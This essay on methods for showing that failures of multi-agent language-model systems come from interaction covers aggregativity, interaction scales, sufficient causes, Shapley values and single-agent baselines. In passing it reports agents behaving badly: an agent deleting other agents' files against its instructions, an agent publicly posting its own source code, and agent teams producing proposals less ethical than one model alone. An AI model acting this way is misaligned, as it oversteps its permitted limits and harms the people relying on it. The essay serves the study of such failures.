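# How to show that a failure of a group of language-model agents comes from their interaction

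## What the claim means and what it has to rule out

A large language model is a program that continues text. An agent is such a model working in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as a search, a command or an edit to a file, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next one. Every agent has its own instructions, its own context (the text the model has before it at that moment), and usually some tools. A multi-agent system is several agents that work on a task and can affect one another through almost any channel. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), counts messages, structured calls between programs, and files that several agents read and write as channels.

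The agents can all be copies of one model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can run many copies of a model and tell one to plan, another to write and a third to check. Each copy has its own context and task, but they all have the same training and the same gaps.

Two arrangements are common in research. In a pipeline, each agent's output is the next agent's input. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. But Reid and colleagues consulted firms for the 2026 report and found that few had connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a job to several workers. Some customer-service systems also pass a query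 from one agent to another, but they often pass along the whole original context and keep only one agent active at a time, so little can go wrong between the agents.

A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, and whether the agents' interaction contributed to it can depend on which outcome one counts as the failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent reads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. Three further agents then order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the trucks. These agents contributed nothing to the misreading, but the hand-offs contributed a good deal to the money spent on useless materials.

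### Four claims in one word

Researchers often call failures in these systems "emergent". Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergent risks as collective failures that arise from interaction and "cannot be predicted from any single agent in isolation". They add that the mechanism behind one group of these risks is "not a single-agent error". Reid and colleagues (2025) summarize the idea as "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hammond and colleagues consider a broader set of risks, those that "emerge, are much more challenging, or are qualitatively different" when there are many agents.

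At least four claims are in play here:

- Novelty: the failure occurs when agents interact and never otherwise.
- Frequency: agents also fail in this way when they work apart, but less often.
- Prediction: nobody could have foreseen the failure from tests of one agent.
- Blame: no single agent is at fault, since each acted reasonably on its instructions and on what it knew.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish novelty from frequency. They write that interaction can introduce new failure modes or make existing ones more or less common. Claims about prediction and blame are often mixed in with these two, but any one of the four can be true while the other three are false.

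An example of novelty is an agent that deletes other agents' files to free up disk space, although its instructions forbid this. The failure requires another agent's files, so it cannot occur when the agent works alone. But a tester could have exposed the behavior by leaving a dummy file in the folder, and the agent that deleted the files is clearly at fault.

Interaction can make an existing failure more frequent. Suppose an agent gets 5% of billing questions wrong when it works alone, and 12% wrong when it first reads a draft from a weaker agent. A tester who pasted some bad drafts into the agent's context would have seen the error rate rise, and one can trace the extra errors to the weaker agent.

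The claim that a failure cannot be predicted from any single agent is the one most easily mistaken for evidence of interaction. For example, three agents from three different developers check invoices without communicating, and the company pays an invoice if two of them approve it. Testing one agent shows how often it errs, but not how often another agent errs on the same invoice. The bad payments are therefore unpredictable from any single agent, as in the definition by Huang and colleagues, even though the agents never interacted. Each bad payment can also be blamed on the two agents that approved it.

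A group of agents can also fail when no agent is at fault and none has communicated with another. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in company workflows, describes a customer who collects credits from several service agents. Each payment stays within the limit of the agent that makes it, but the total exceeds the company's cap. Anyone who adds up the limits can predict this, and the agents need not tell each other anything for it to happen. One agent that met the same customer in five separate sessions, with no memory from one to the next, could overspend in the same way. *EAIR* nevertheless classes the case as an interaction failure, because it treats a shared action as a point at which roles interact. That is a broader use of "interaction" than most people have in mind when they say that a failure emerged between agents. But *EAIR* does not accept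 a broken rule as sufficient evidence that interaction broke it. The record must also show where the agents interacted and how this contributed.

Persuasive examples usually combine several of the claims, which is probably why one word came to cover them all. In another invented case from the 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable", which in engineering means only that it is no longer about to fail. The second agent takes it to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout. The failure needs two agents, and neither made a mistake by the standards of its own job, so the claims about novelty and blame both look right. The claim about prediction is more doubtful, because a tester could send the announcement agent that one sentence and read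 what it publishes.

An interaction-emergent failure can be defined as a failure that depends on what agents pass to one another, and that does not appear, or appears less often, when the same agents work without that exchange. This definition rests on novelty and frequency because an experiment can in principle settle both, by comparing runs with the exchange to runs without it. Prediction and blame do not identify a cause, though prediction matters to whoever has to approve an agent before release, and blame matters to whoever has to pay for the damage.

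### What else could have caused it

Even people watching a group of agents can be wrong about whether interaction caused a failure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies on agents with access to email, chat and files, recounts how an owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly, became alarmed and shut one down. It later turned out that a human user had stepped in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more. The researchers then tried to produce such a loop deliberately. In one attempt, an agent named Flux mistook its own earlier chat messages, which carried its user ID, for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare notes with the supposed copy. A transcript would look like two confused agents encouraging each other, but Flux had become confused by its own messages alone.

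Even when no human is involved and there is no mistaken identity, a group's bad result can have at least five other explanations.

A pipeline of agents can fail far more often than any of its members just because their separate errors add up. If five agents each spoil their step in 5% of runs, independently of one another, and one spoiled step spoils the result, then the pipeline fails in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of runs. Interaction explains none of these failures, since one agent that performed all five steps at the same error rates would fail just as often. Harm from interaction would have to raise the failure rate above 23%, for instance because a mistake at step two makes a fresh mistake at step three more likely. When Hammond and colleagues warn that errors acceptable in isolation could "compound" in networks of agents, the word covers both the accumulation of separate errors and their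 amplification through interaction.

Copies of one model can also share errors. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe five fraud-detection agents built as variants of the same base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, all five agents let the fraud through, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. This can happen without any agent influencing another, even though it looks like groupthink. The overlap is called error correlation, the degree to which agents are wrong on the same cases. Reid and colleagues distinguish conformity, which requires influence between agents, from the shared blind spot, which comes from how the developer specified the system. But they then list both as failure modes that emerge from agent interactions, which obscures the distinction.

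The division of the task is a third candidate. Splitting work, information or responsibility among agents can change the result even if they never talk. In another example from that report, two agents at a retailer receive a forecast that demand for retro game consoles will rise by 300%. One orders stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the other raises them by 250%, and demand collapses just as the consoles arrive. If anything, the agents communicated too little, and a single agent with both jobs would at least have had both decisions in the same context. Design faults of this kind are common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of seven multi-agent frameworks in which Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly 42% of failures to specification and system design, such as unclear roles, and 37% to misalignment between agents. Failures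 in multi-agent systems therefore often have causes other than interaction.

A debate gives each agent a longer context and several more attempts at the question, and either could change its answer even if the content of the other agents' messages had no effect. Agents may lose track of earlier instructions as their context fills up, and an agent asked to reconsider a correct answer may abandon it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed multi-round discussions and found that many failures appeared only after agents had first seen their peers' answers. Either the peers' answers or the act of revising could explain this timing, because agents first revise their own answers when they first see others'. Separating the two requires a reflection control, in which agents revise their answers for the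 same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. A collection of failures also leaves out the discussions in which reading a peer's answer led an agent to correct a mistake.

Finally, the claim has to rule out chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agents can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A system with a true failure rate of 20% will typically show a rate between 10% and 32% over 50 independent runs, by chance alone. The difference between two such sets of runs varies even more. A single spectacular incident is weaker evidence than either, because people tend to write up only the runs that go wrong.

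Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure, and interaction can also contribute. The practical question is how much of the failure rate each accounts for.

### Three reviewers

Suppose a software company uses three agents, all copies of one model, to review every code change (a proposed edit to a program) before it goes live. To test the arrangement, the engineers collect changes they know to be faulty. Each agent, reviewing alone, wrongly approves 20% of them. The engineers then let the three agents read one another's comments, discuss each change and take a majority vote. The group also wrongly approves 20%.

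The discussion didn't introduce a new kind of failure, since every agent already approves faulty changes on its own. It could still have done harm by making that failure more frequent, but the engineers could easily disagree about whether it did. One of them compares the group with a single-agent baseline, in which the same model does the whole review alone. She sees a failure rate of 20% in both cases and concludes that the discussion tripled the cost and changed nothing. Her colleague objects that three reviewers ought to catch faults that one reviewer misses, so the discussion must have cancelled that advantage. Someone else answers that copies of one model probably miss the same faults, in which case there was no advantage to lose.

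The two figures are compatible with all of this. They are also compatible with the discussion having corrected some verdicts and spoiled as many others, because the faulty changes that the group approves need not be the ones that each agent approves alone. The engineers have not measured the error rate of the same three agents as a non-communicating group, voting on the same changes by the same majority rule without reading one another's comments. That rate depends on how much the agents' errors overlap, so it can't be worked out from the 20% alone.

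## Formal definitions of interaction

The three engineers disagree because each has a different idea of what the failure rate would be if the discussion made no difference. Any definition of interaction has to supply that expected rate. At least four definitions could serve for agents, one each from the philosophy of biology, statistics, epidemiology and game theory, and they can give different verdicts on the same data. (Information theory has a further measure, synergy, which analysts calculate from recorded runs.)

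### Wimsatt's conditions

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, approaches the question from the other side. He asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and treats emergence as any departure from that state. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property of a system must meet to be a mere aggregate. Each suggests a test on a group of agents whose failure rate is the property in question:

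- Exchange of parts: the property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them. A tester can let two reviewers speak in the opposite order, or replace one with another agent that has the same error rate alone.
- Change of number: adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind. A tester can run the group with two, three, five and nine agents and check whether one formula fits all the failure rates.
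- Regrouping: the property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts together in different clusters. A tester can compare nine agents working as one group with three teams of three.
- No cooperation or inhibition: no part helps or hinders another in producing the property. A tester can measure each agent's errors on the same inputs, with and without the other agents' messages.

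Wimsatt illustrates the last condition with hemoglobin, whose four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate units would. Biologists can compare it with lamprey hemoglobin, which has a single unit. A group of agents that do not communicate provides the same kind of comparison.

An aggregate can be a product as well as a sum. Wimsatt's example is a row of idealized amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal's strength by a fixed factor. The total amplification is the product of these factors, regardless of the amplifiers' order or grouping. The pipeline of five agents with independent errors is an aggregate of this sort, since its success rate is the same whichever agent goes first.

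Wimsatt then shows that such an example easily misleads, because all those rearrangements kept the amplifiers in a single row. If some are connected side by side instead, swapping two amplifiers can change the total. Likewise, a team that shuffles the order of reviewers in a pipeline and sees no change has tested only pipelines. Real amplifiers also multiply a signal by a constant factor only within a certain range of inputs, so their order matters even in a row. This problem is probably more severe for agents. A developer usually measures an agent's error rate on clean inputs, but in a pipeline the agent receives whatever the previous agent produced. If its error rate is 5% on clean inputs and 30% on garbled ones, the pipeline violates the condition against cooperation, because one agent's mistake makes another's more likely.

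This account is too broad because it would count any failure whose rate depends on how the agents are organized as interaction-emergent, even if the failure doesn't depend on what agents pass to one another. For example, nine reviewers might vote on a change without communicating, and four might wrongly approve it. A plain majority vote rejects the change by five votes to four. Regrouping the same reviewers can reverse this outcome. If they are split into three teams that each decide by majority, and two of the teams each contain two mistaken reviewers, those two teams approve the change and it passes by two teams to one.

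The account also allows emergent failures to be predictable. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor, connected in the right way to a voltage source, form an oscillator. None of the parts oscillates alone, so the oscillation depends on their organization, but engineers can calculate its frequency from the properties of the parts. Wimsatt regards this as an ordinary case of emergence.

Whether a property is an aggregate also depends on what counts as a part. If agents talk freely within teams but never between them, the failure rate of the whole group might be a simple aggregate of the teams' failure rates but not of the individual agents' failure rates.

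### Statistical interaction and scale

Wimsatt's conditions can show that organization matters, but they don't measure how much. Statisticians measure interaction by changing two factors separately and together. Suppose a company uses two agents to produce market reports. A researcher collects the figures, and a writer checks them and drafts the text. Each can run on a strong model or a cheap one, and a report fails if it contains a wrong figure. The failure rate is 0.1 when both agents use the strong model, 0.3 when only the researcher or only the writer uses the cheap one, and 0.5 when both use the cheap one.

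The interaction contrast is the failure rate with both factors present, minus the two rates with only one factor present, plus the rate with neither. Here it is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0, so there is no interaction on this measure. Each cheap model adds 0.2 to the failure rate, whether or not the other agent also uses one.

But one could equally work from the success rate. A report succeeds only if nothing spoils it, so if the agents spoil reports independently, their effects on the success rate should multiply. One cheap model reduces the success rate from 0.9 to 0.7, a factor of 7/9. Two should reduce it to 0.9 × 7/9 × 7/9, or about 0.544, for a failure rate of 0.456. The observed failure rate of 0.5 is now 0.044 higher than expected.

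Other rules for combining the effects give different answers. Since each cheap model triples the failure rate, one could argue that two should multiply it by nine. Logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, usually multiplies effects on the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) rather than on the failure rate.

| Rule for combining the two effects | Expected failure rate with both cheap | Observed rate of 0.5 |
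|---|---|---|
| Increases in the failure rate add up | 0.500 | as expected |
| Success rates multiply | 0.456 | 0.044 too high |
| Odds of failure multiply | 0.623 | 0.123 too low |
| Failure rates multiply | 0.900 | 0.400 too low |

The same four measurements therefore show no interaction, a harmful one or a protective one, depending on the rule. For the same reason, the claim that a group's failures exceed "the sum of individual errors" is ambiguous. In the five-agent pipeline, the error rates add up to 25%, but independent errors would make 23% of runs fail, because a run with two or more errors counts as one failure. If the pipeline failed in 24% of runs, its failure rate would be lower than the sum but higher than independence predicts.

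When each agent can spoil a result, multiplying success rates is usually the most sensible rule because it follows from a definite account of how failures happen. But that account assumes the agents fail independently, which can't be taken for granted with language models. Say that out of 100 reports, 10 fail even with strong models, a cheap researcher spoils 20 more, and a cheap writer also spoils 20 more. If using both cheap models spoils only reports that at least one of them would spoil alone, then 30 reports fail when the two sets of 20 are the same, 50 fail when the sets don't overlap, and partial overlap gives a total in between. The excess of 0.044 might therefore mean only that the two agents have trouble with different reports.

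A zero contrast doesn't rule out harm from communication either, because statistical interaction is a relation between two factors, not an exchange between agents. For example, the first factor could be whether the agents use a cheap model instead of a strong one, and the second whether they can read one another's messages. With the same four rates, the contrast is still zero, but the exchange raises the failure rate by 0.2 with both strong and cheap models. This is a large interaction-emergent failure in the sense of frequency. Finding it requires measuring the effect of the exchange itself, because the contrast only measures whether this effect is larger with cheap models than with strong ones.

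### Failures that need two causes

Epidemiologists have a definition of interaction that does not require choosing a scale. It builds on Kenneth Rothman's idea of a sufficient cause, a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee an outcome. A disease may have several sufficient causes, and each can have several components. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, turned this idea into conditions that can be tested on data.

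Two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction if every possible description of the outcomes in terms of sufficient causes includes at least one sufficient cause containing both factors. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, prove that this holds exactly when there is at least one individual for whom the outcome occurs with both factors present but would not occur with either one alone. For agents, the individuals are tasks, so the question is whether any report fails when both models are cheap but would have been fine if only one were.

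Failure rates can show that some tasks fail only when two factors are both present, even though one can never observe the same task under two arrangements at once. VanderWeele and Richardson's theorem states that if the failure rate with both factors exceeds the sum of the rates with each alone, then some individuals fail only with both. For example, suppose the market reports never fail with two strong models, fail at a rate of 0.1 when either agent alone uses a cheap model, and fail at a rate of 0.5 when both do. Out of 100 reports, 10 fail when only the researcher uses a cheap model and 10 fail when only the writer does, so at most 20 different reports fail with one cheap model. Since 50 fail with two, at least 30 reports fail only when both agents use cheap models. This holds however the errors overlap, so it does not depend on the independence that complicated the choice of scale.

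In the case with rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum of the single rates is 0.6, so the theorem doesn't establish that any report needs both cheap models to fail. Such reports may still exist. If each cheap model alone spoils the same 20 reports, only 30 reports fail with at most one cheap model, and 20 more must fail only with two. If they spoil different reports, there may be no reports that fail only with two. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) point out in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* that conditions like these are sufficient for an interaction but not necessary. A tester can learn more by running the same reports repeatedly through all four arrangements and checking which ones fail.

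The theorem rests on several assumptions, some of which are awkward for agents:

- No confounding: nothing else may differ between the arrangements that affects failure. Random assignment of tasks achieves this. Company logs usually don't, since operators may well give the easy reports to the cheap models.
- No interference: the outcome for one task must not depend on the arrangement used for another. The standard counterexample is a vaccine trial, in which one person's vaccination protects other people. With agents, the danger is a memory or a shared folder that survives from run to run, so the tester has to reset both.
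- Fixed outcomes: for a given task and a given arrangement, there must be one definite result.

Language models choose words partly at random, which violates the assumption of fixed outcomes. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) extends the theory to outcomes that vary by chance even for one individual. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), it does so by giving each sufficient cause an additional random variable that determines whether the cause is sufficient on a given occasion. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) explains that more recent frameworks go further by dropping the assumption that a question about what would have happened has a unique answer.

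For the simple test, there is also an elementary way around the problem, which is to treat each run, including all its random draws, as an individual. Nobody can say which run with a strong writer corresponds to which run with a cheap one, but the counting argument uses only failure rates, so it gives the same minimum of 30% under every possible matching. The conclusion is weaker than before because it concerns a share of runs and doesn't identify any particular report. The argument also assumes that there is a fact about how a run would have gone with a different model, an assumption that some of the newer frameworks drop.

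VanderWeele and Robins note that more powerful tests are available if the factors have monotonic effects, meaning that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. In that case, every report that fails with two strong models also fails when either one is replaced with a cheap model, so adding the two single-factor failure rates counts these reports twice. Subtracting them once lowers the threshold, so an interaction contrast above zero is enough to show that some cases need both factors. I see little reason to think that effects are monotonic for agents. A cheap model sometimes avoids a strong model's mistake. If the factor is communication, monotonicity implies that discussion never corrects a wrong answer, but correcting wrong answers is the main reason developers let agents debate.

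When one agent's work passes through others, whether two errors interact can depend on which other factors the tester includes. An abstract example from VanderWeele and Richardson applies directly to agents. Suppose a false figure reaches the final report only if the researcher gets it wrong and a checker misses it, and the report fails exactly when it contains a false figure. If the only factors are the researcher's error and the checker's error, they have a sufficient-cause interaction. If the tester adds the false figure as a third factor and inserts or removes it by hand, the figure alone is sufficient and the interaction disappears. Both results are correct, because the two errors cause the failure through the false figure, and holding the figure fixed removes their joint effect. Adding a factor that the agents can't influence, such as the topic of the report, never makes an interaction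 disappear.

Even a positive result doesn't show that agents influenced one another. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote, without communicating, whether to approve a change. One reviewer never makes a mistake. Each of the other two is either strong, and also makes no mistakes, or weak, and independently approves 40% of faulty changes. A faulty change passes only if both of these reviewers approve it, so the failure rate is 0.16 when both are weak and 0 in the other three cases. This is a clear sufficient-cause interaction, but it comes entirely from the voting rule.

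A test for harm from communication must include communication as one of its factors. Suppose a group of strong reviewers wrongly approves 2% of faulty changes when they work apart and 3% when they discuss them. With one cheap member, the group wrongly approves 5% apart and 15% in discussion. Since 15% is 7 points more than the sum of 3% and 5%, at least 7% of the faulty changes pass only when the group has both a cheap member and a discussion, and these failures are called interaction-emergent.

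### Coalitions of agents

With more than two agents, one might want to know which of them are jointly responsible for a failure. Cooperative game theory studies what every possible group of players, called a coalition, can achieve. To apply it to failures, let S be a set of the agents under study, and let v(S) be the failure rate when reference agents replace all the agents outside S. In the market-report example, the agents under study are the cheap ones and the reference agents are the strong ones, so v(∅) is the failure rate of two strong models.

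The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a coalition's result that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of agents in S.

For a single agent, the dividend is the failure rate with only that agent under study minus the failure rate with none. For a pair, it is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is the interaction contrast again. For three agents, it is the rate with all three, minus the rates for the three pairs, plus the rates for the three individuals, minus the rate with none. A positive dividend for a trio means the three together cause more failures than one would expect from the agents individually and in pairs. Under this account, an interaction-emergent failure is a positive dividend for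 a coalition of two or more agents.

Dividends are sums and differences of failure rates, so they depend on scale just as the interaction contrast does. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of agents, because each coalition needs its own set of runs and ten agents have 1,024 coalitions. With 100 runs for each arrangement, the margin of error is about ±0.17 for the interaction contrast in the first market-report example and about ±0.25 for the dividend of a trio with failure rates around 0.3.

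Researchers more often report the Shapley value, which gives each agent a single score. An agent's score is the change in the failure rate when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents under study could join one at a time. The scores add up to the total increase in the failure rate. The Shapley value also equals the sum an agent receives when each coalition's dividend is divided equally among its members: its own dividend, plus half of the dividend of each pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of each trio, and so on.

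This equal division hides the interaction. The table gives failure rates for three versions of the market-report system. In all three, each agent's Shapley value is 0.2.

| | Neither cheap | Researcher cheap | Writer cheap | Both cheap | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only joint harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Either one is enough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

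These systems need different repairs. If both agents use cheap models and the company can afford to upgrade only one, the upgrade removes half of the extra failures when each cheap model does harm separately, all of them when the harm occurs only if both models are cheap, and none when either cheap model is enough to cause them all. The company can't tell from the Shapley values which of these systems it has.

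Shapley values are still useful because people often want to divide responsibility for a failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested software that computes these values for agent runs. The test used a planted failure that required mistakes at two steps, which received scores of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah treats this nearly even split as correct, and it is correct as a division of responsibility. But two steps that each did about that much damage on their own would have received the same scores, so the scores don't show whether the failure came from an interaction.

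Every result in this account also depends on the reference agents. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley value to individual actions, and its reference is an action that experts have marked as safe. A different reference can reverse a conclusion. In the system with failure rates of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the pair has a dividend of 0.3. The cheap researcher does little damage when the writer is strong, perhaps because a strong writer corrects most of its wrong figures. Suppose the reference writer is instead a simple program that copies the figures without checking them. The cheap researcher might then cause a failure rate of 0.4 by itself. If the other three rates stay the same, the pair's dividend is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 0. The interaction disappears even though the two cheap agents behave identically in both calculations,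 because the choice of reference determines whether we blame the cheap writer for missing errors that a strong writer would have caught.

### What to decide before the runs

All four accounts define interaction as a difference between the results of running the agents together and running them in some other way, so a transcript of one failed run can't satisfy any of the definitions. None of them requires that the failure was impossible to foresee or that every agent was blameless. In all of them, whether a failure is attributed to interaction depends on what one counts as a part, a factor or a player.

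A weakness shared by all these definitions is that agents can count as interacting even if they never communicated, because a voting rule or a division of the work can produce an interaction. To make a claim about communication, an experimenter has to switch it on and off while keeping the agents, the tasks and the rule for combining answers the same.

The examples show how much freedom is left even then. With four failure rates in hand, an experimenter can choose a scale that makes the interaction positive, negative or zero, or a reference agent that makes it vanish. These decisions are therefore worth recording before anyone has seen the results:

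- which outcome counts as a failure, and on which tasks;
- which factors will change, and whether communication is one of them;
- what replaces an agent or a message when it is absent;
- how separate effects should combine if there is no interaction, and why;
- whether any factor could also prevent failures;
- how many runs each arrangement will get, and how large a difference would matter.

How effects combine is the hardest question to settle by argument, because the answer requires an assumption about how the agents' errors overlap. The experimenter can sometimes avoid the question by measuring the expected failure rate directly in a group of agents that don't communicate. Any blind spots the agents share also affect that group, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent.

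## Comparing the group with one agent alone

Many studies that attribute a failure to interaction have a single-agent baseline but no group of agents that don't communicate. By comparing a team with one agent, a developer can learn whether the team does worse than the simpler system she could have built instead. She learns much less about why, because a team of nine agents differs from one agent in many ways besides the messages.

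### What the baseline has to match

In a fair baseline, the lone agent has everything the group had except the other agents. At least seven things need to match, and a mismatch in any of them can create or hide a gap between the two systems.

- Model: a team on a cheap model will usually do worse than a lone agent on a strong one, whatever its members tell each other. Even when both use the same model, a gap can stay hidden if the model fails so often alone that a team can hardly fail more.
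- Information: a lone agent that reads the client's whole file can notice a conflict between two documents that no team member saw together. If it reads only a summary, it may repeat the team's mistake and hide the gap.
- Instructions: an agent with the role of sales director may push harder for revenue even if it has no colleagues, so the lone agent should read the role descriptions too. A safety reminder that only the team receives can hide a gap.
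- Tools: a team with access to a terminal can do damage that a lone agent without one can't. It can also run tests and catch mistakes that the lone agent would miss.
- Computation: agents usually do better when they can reason for longer. A team that spends five times as much as a lone agent and fails equally often may be concealing some harm from the exchange.
- Number of attempts: suppose an agent refuses a harmful request in 60% of runs. Three such agents working apart produce at least one usable answer in 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of runs (if they refuse independently), against 40% for one agent. The team looks more willing to do harm although no agent influenced another. If any member could veto the answer, the same three agents would produce one in only 0.4³, or 6%, of runs.
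- Scope of responsibility: a lone agent answers for the whole result, while a team member usually answers for one part of it.

The usual baseline can't match the narrower scope of each agent in a group, because a single agent given the whole task is also responsible for all of it. To isolate the effect of narrower scope, an experimenter needs another condition in which an agent works alone on only part of the task.

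### Equal budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often measure computation by counting them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking tokens", which are tokens used for intermediate reasoning, not for the prompt or the final answer. Each question required combining several facts. In the main comparison, the team's planner divided the question into steps, a series of agents each took one step with an equal share of the budget, and a final agent combined the results.

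With a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The step-by-step team answered 37.6% correctly, and a team that debated answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the teams scored 36.4% and 37.0% and the single agent scored 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that budget as too small for useful reasoning. They conclude that one agent matches or beats the teams at every larger budget.

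Tran and Kiela's explanation uses a standard result in information theory. Let C be everything in the lone agent's context, and let M be the messages that a team would write from C. Anyone with C could write the same messages and apply the next agent's rule to them, so the lowest achievable error rate from C is no higher than from M. This limit applies to the best possible use of the context. Real models often use long contexts badly, so a message that leaves out distracting material can still help. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams become competitive as the lone agent's use of its context gets worse. The argument also requires that the messages contain nothing from outside C, so it doesn't apply when team members look up new facts with tools.

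A single agent and a team with the same nominal token budget may do different amounts of reasoning. When Tran and Kiela requested more thinking from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the visible reasoning from a single call levelled off well below the budget, while a team with the same budget produced more by making several calls. This could make teams look better than they are. The results are also least clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one of the two sets of questions, with a nominal budget of 500 tokens, it scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in both the step-by-step team and the debate. Tran and Kiela treat systems as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient criterion because intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

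### The factor of 17.2

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and arrangement. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of group: independent agents that never communicate, a centralized group under an orchestrator, a decentralized group that debates, and a hybrid of the last two. The paper reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. The first figure is easy to misread as meaning that a group of agents fails 17 times as often as one agent.

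That is impossible here. The single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and failed on 53.4%, so even a group that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The independent groups succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, so their failure rate was 1.18 times that of the single agents. Kim and colleagues define this ratio separately, as task-level error amplification, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

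The 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor. Kim and colleagues describe it as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and estimate it from the tokens in the run records. In their regression, which controlled for the other measures of coordination, neither the factor (p = 0.66) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was a statistically significant predictor of which systems succeed.

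A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that the 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents err independently and one error spoils the result, as in the five-agent pipeline, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues used groups of up to four, so the ratio could be at most four. *Biological Motifs* cites the 17.2 as well, but the figure must measure something other than the ratio the theorem limits.

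The largest factor, 17.2, also comes from the independent agents, which do not communicate. A program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the factor can't be measuring agents misleading one another.

Kim and colleagues' results on PlanCraft, a benchmark in which agents plan how to make objects in the game Minecraft, show how a single-agent baseline can mislead:

| Arrangement on PlanCraft | Failure rate |
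|---|---|
| Single agent | 43% |
| Hybrid group | 65% |
| Decentralized group | 67% |
| Centralized group | 72% |
| Independent group, no communication | 83% |

The group that debated failed less often than the group without communication, so communication may well have prevented failures. Someone who saw only the first and third rows would probably conclude instead that debate raised the failure rate by 24 points. We can't be sure that communication helped, because joining several plans without comparing them is a poor way to combine them, and agents in groups also had fewer steps each. Dividing the task seems to have caused much of the increase in failures. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting,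 although only the third job was necessary.

On tasks that divide naturally into parts, the groups did better. In financial analysis, the centralized group succeeded on 63.1% of tasks and the single agent on 34.9%. Some of this difference could come from computation, since the groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, by Kim and colleagues' figures. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but they matched the maximum number of steps rather than the number of tokens.

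### Teams that are less ethical than their members

A difference in accuracy between a group and a single agent often has an ordinary explanation, such as a smaller budget. It is more surprising when a group does something that the same model would refuse to do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked for such cases in 12 tasks. Ten require a consulting proposal and are modelled on conduct that US federal agencies have penalized, such as discriminatory lending. The other two require software: a news recommender that has to choose from articles that include fake news, and a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

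In the consulting tasks, the team consists of managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and a communications director writes the final proposal. Seven language models grade each proposal from 1 to 7 for ethics, using a rubric that Shen and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They use a separate rubric for business value.

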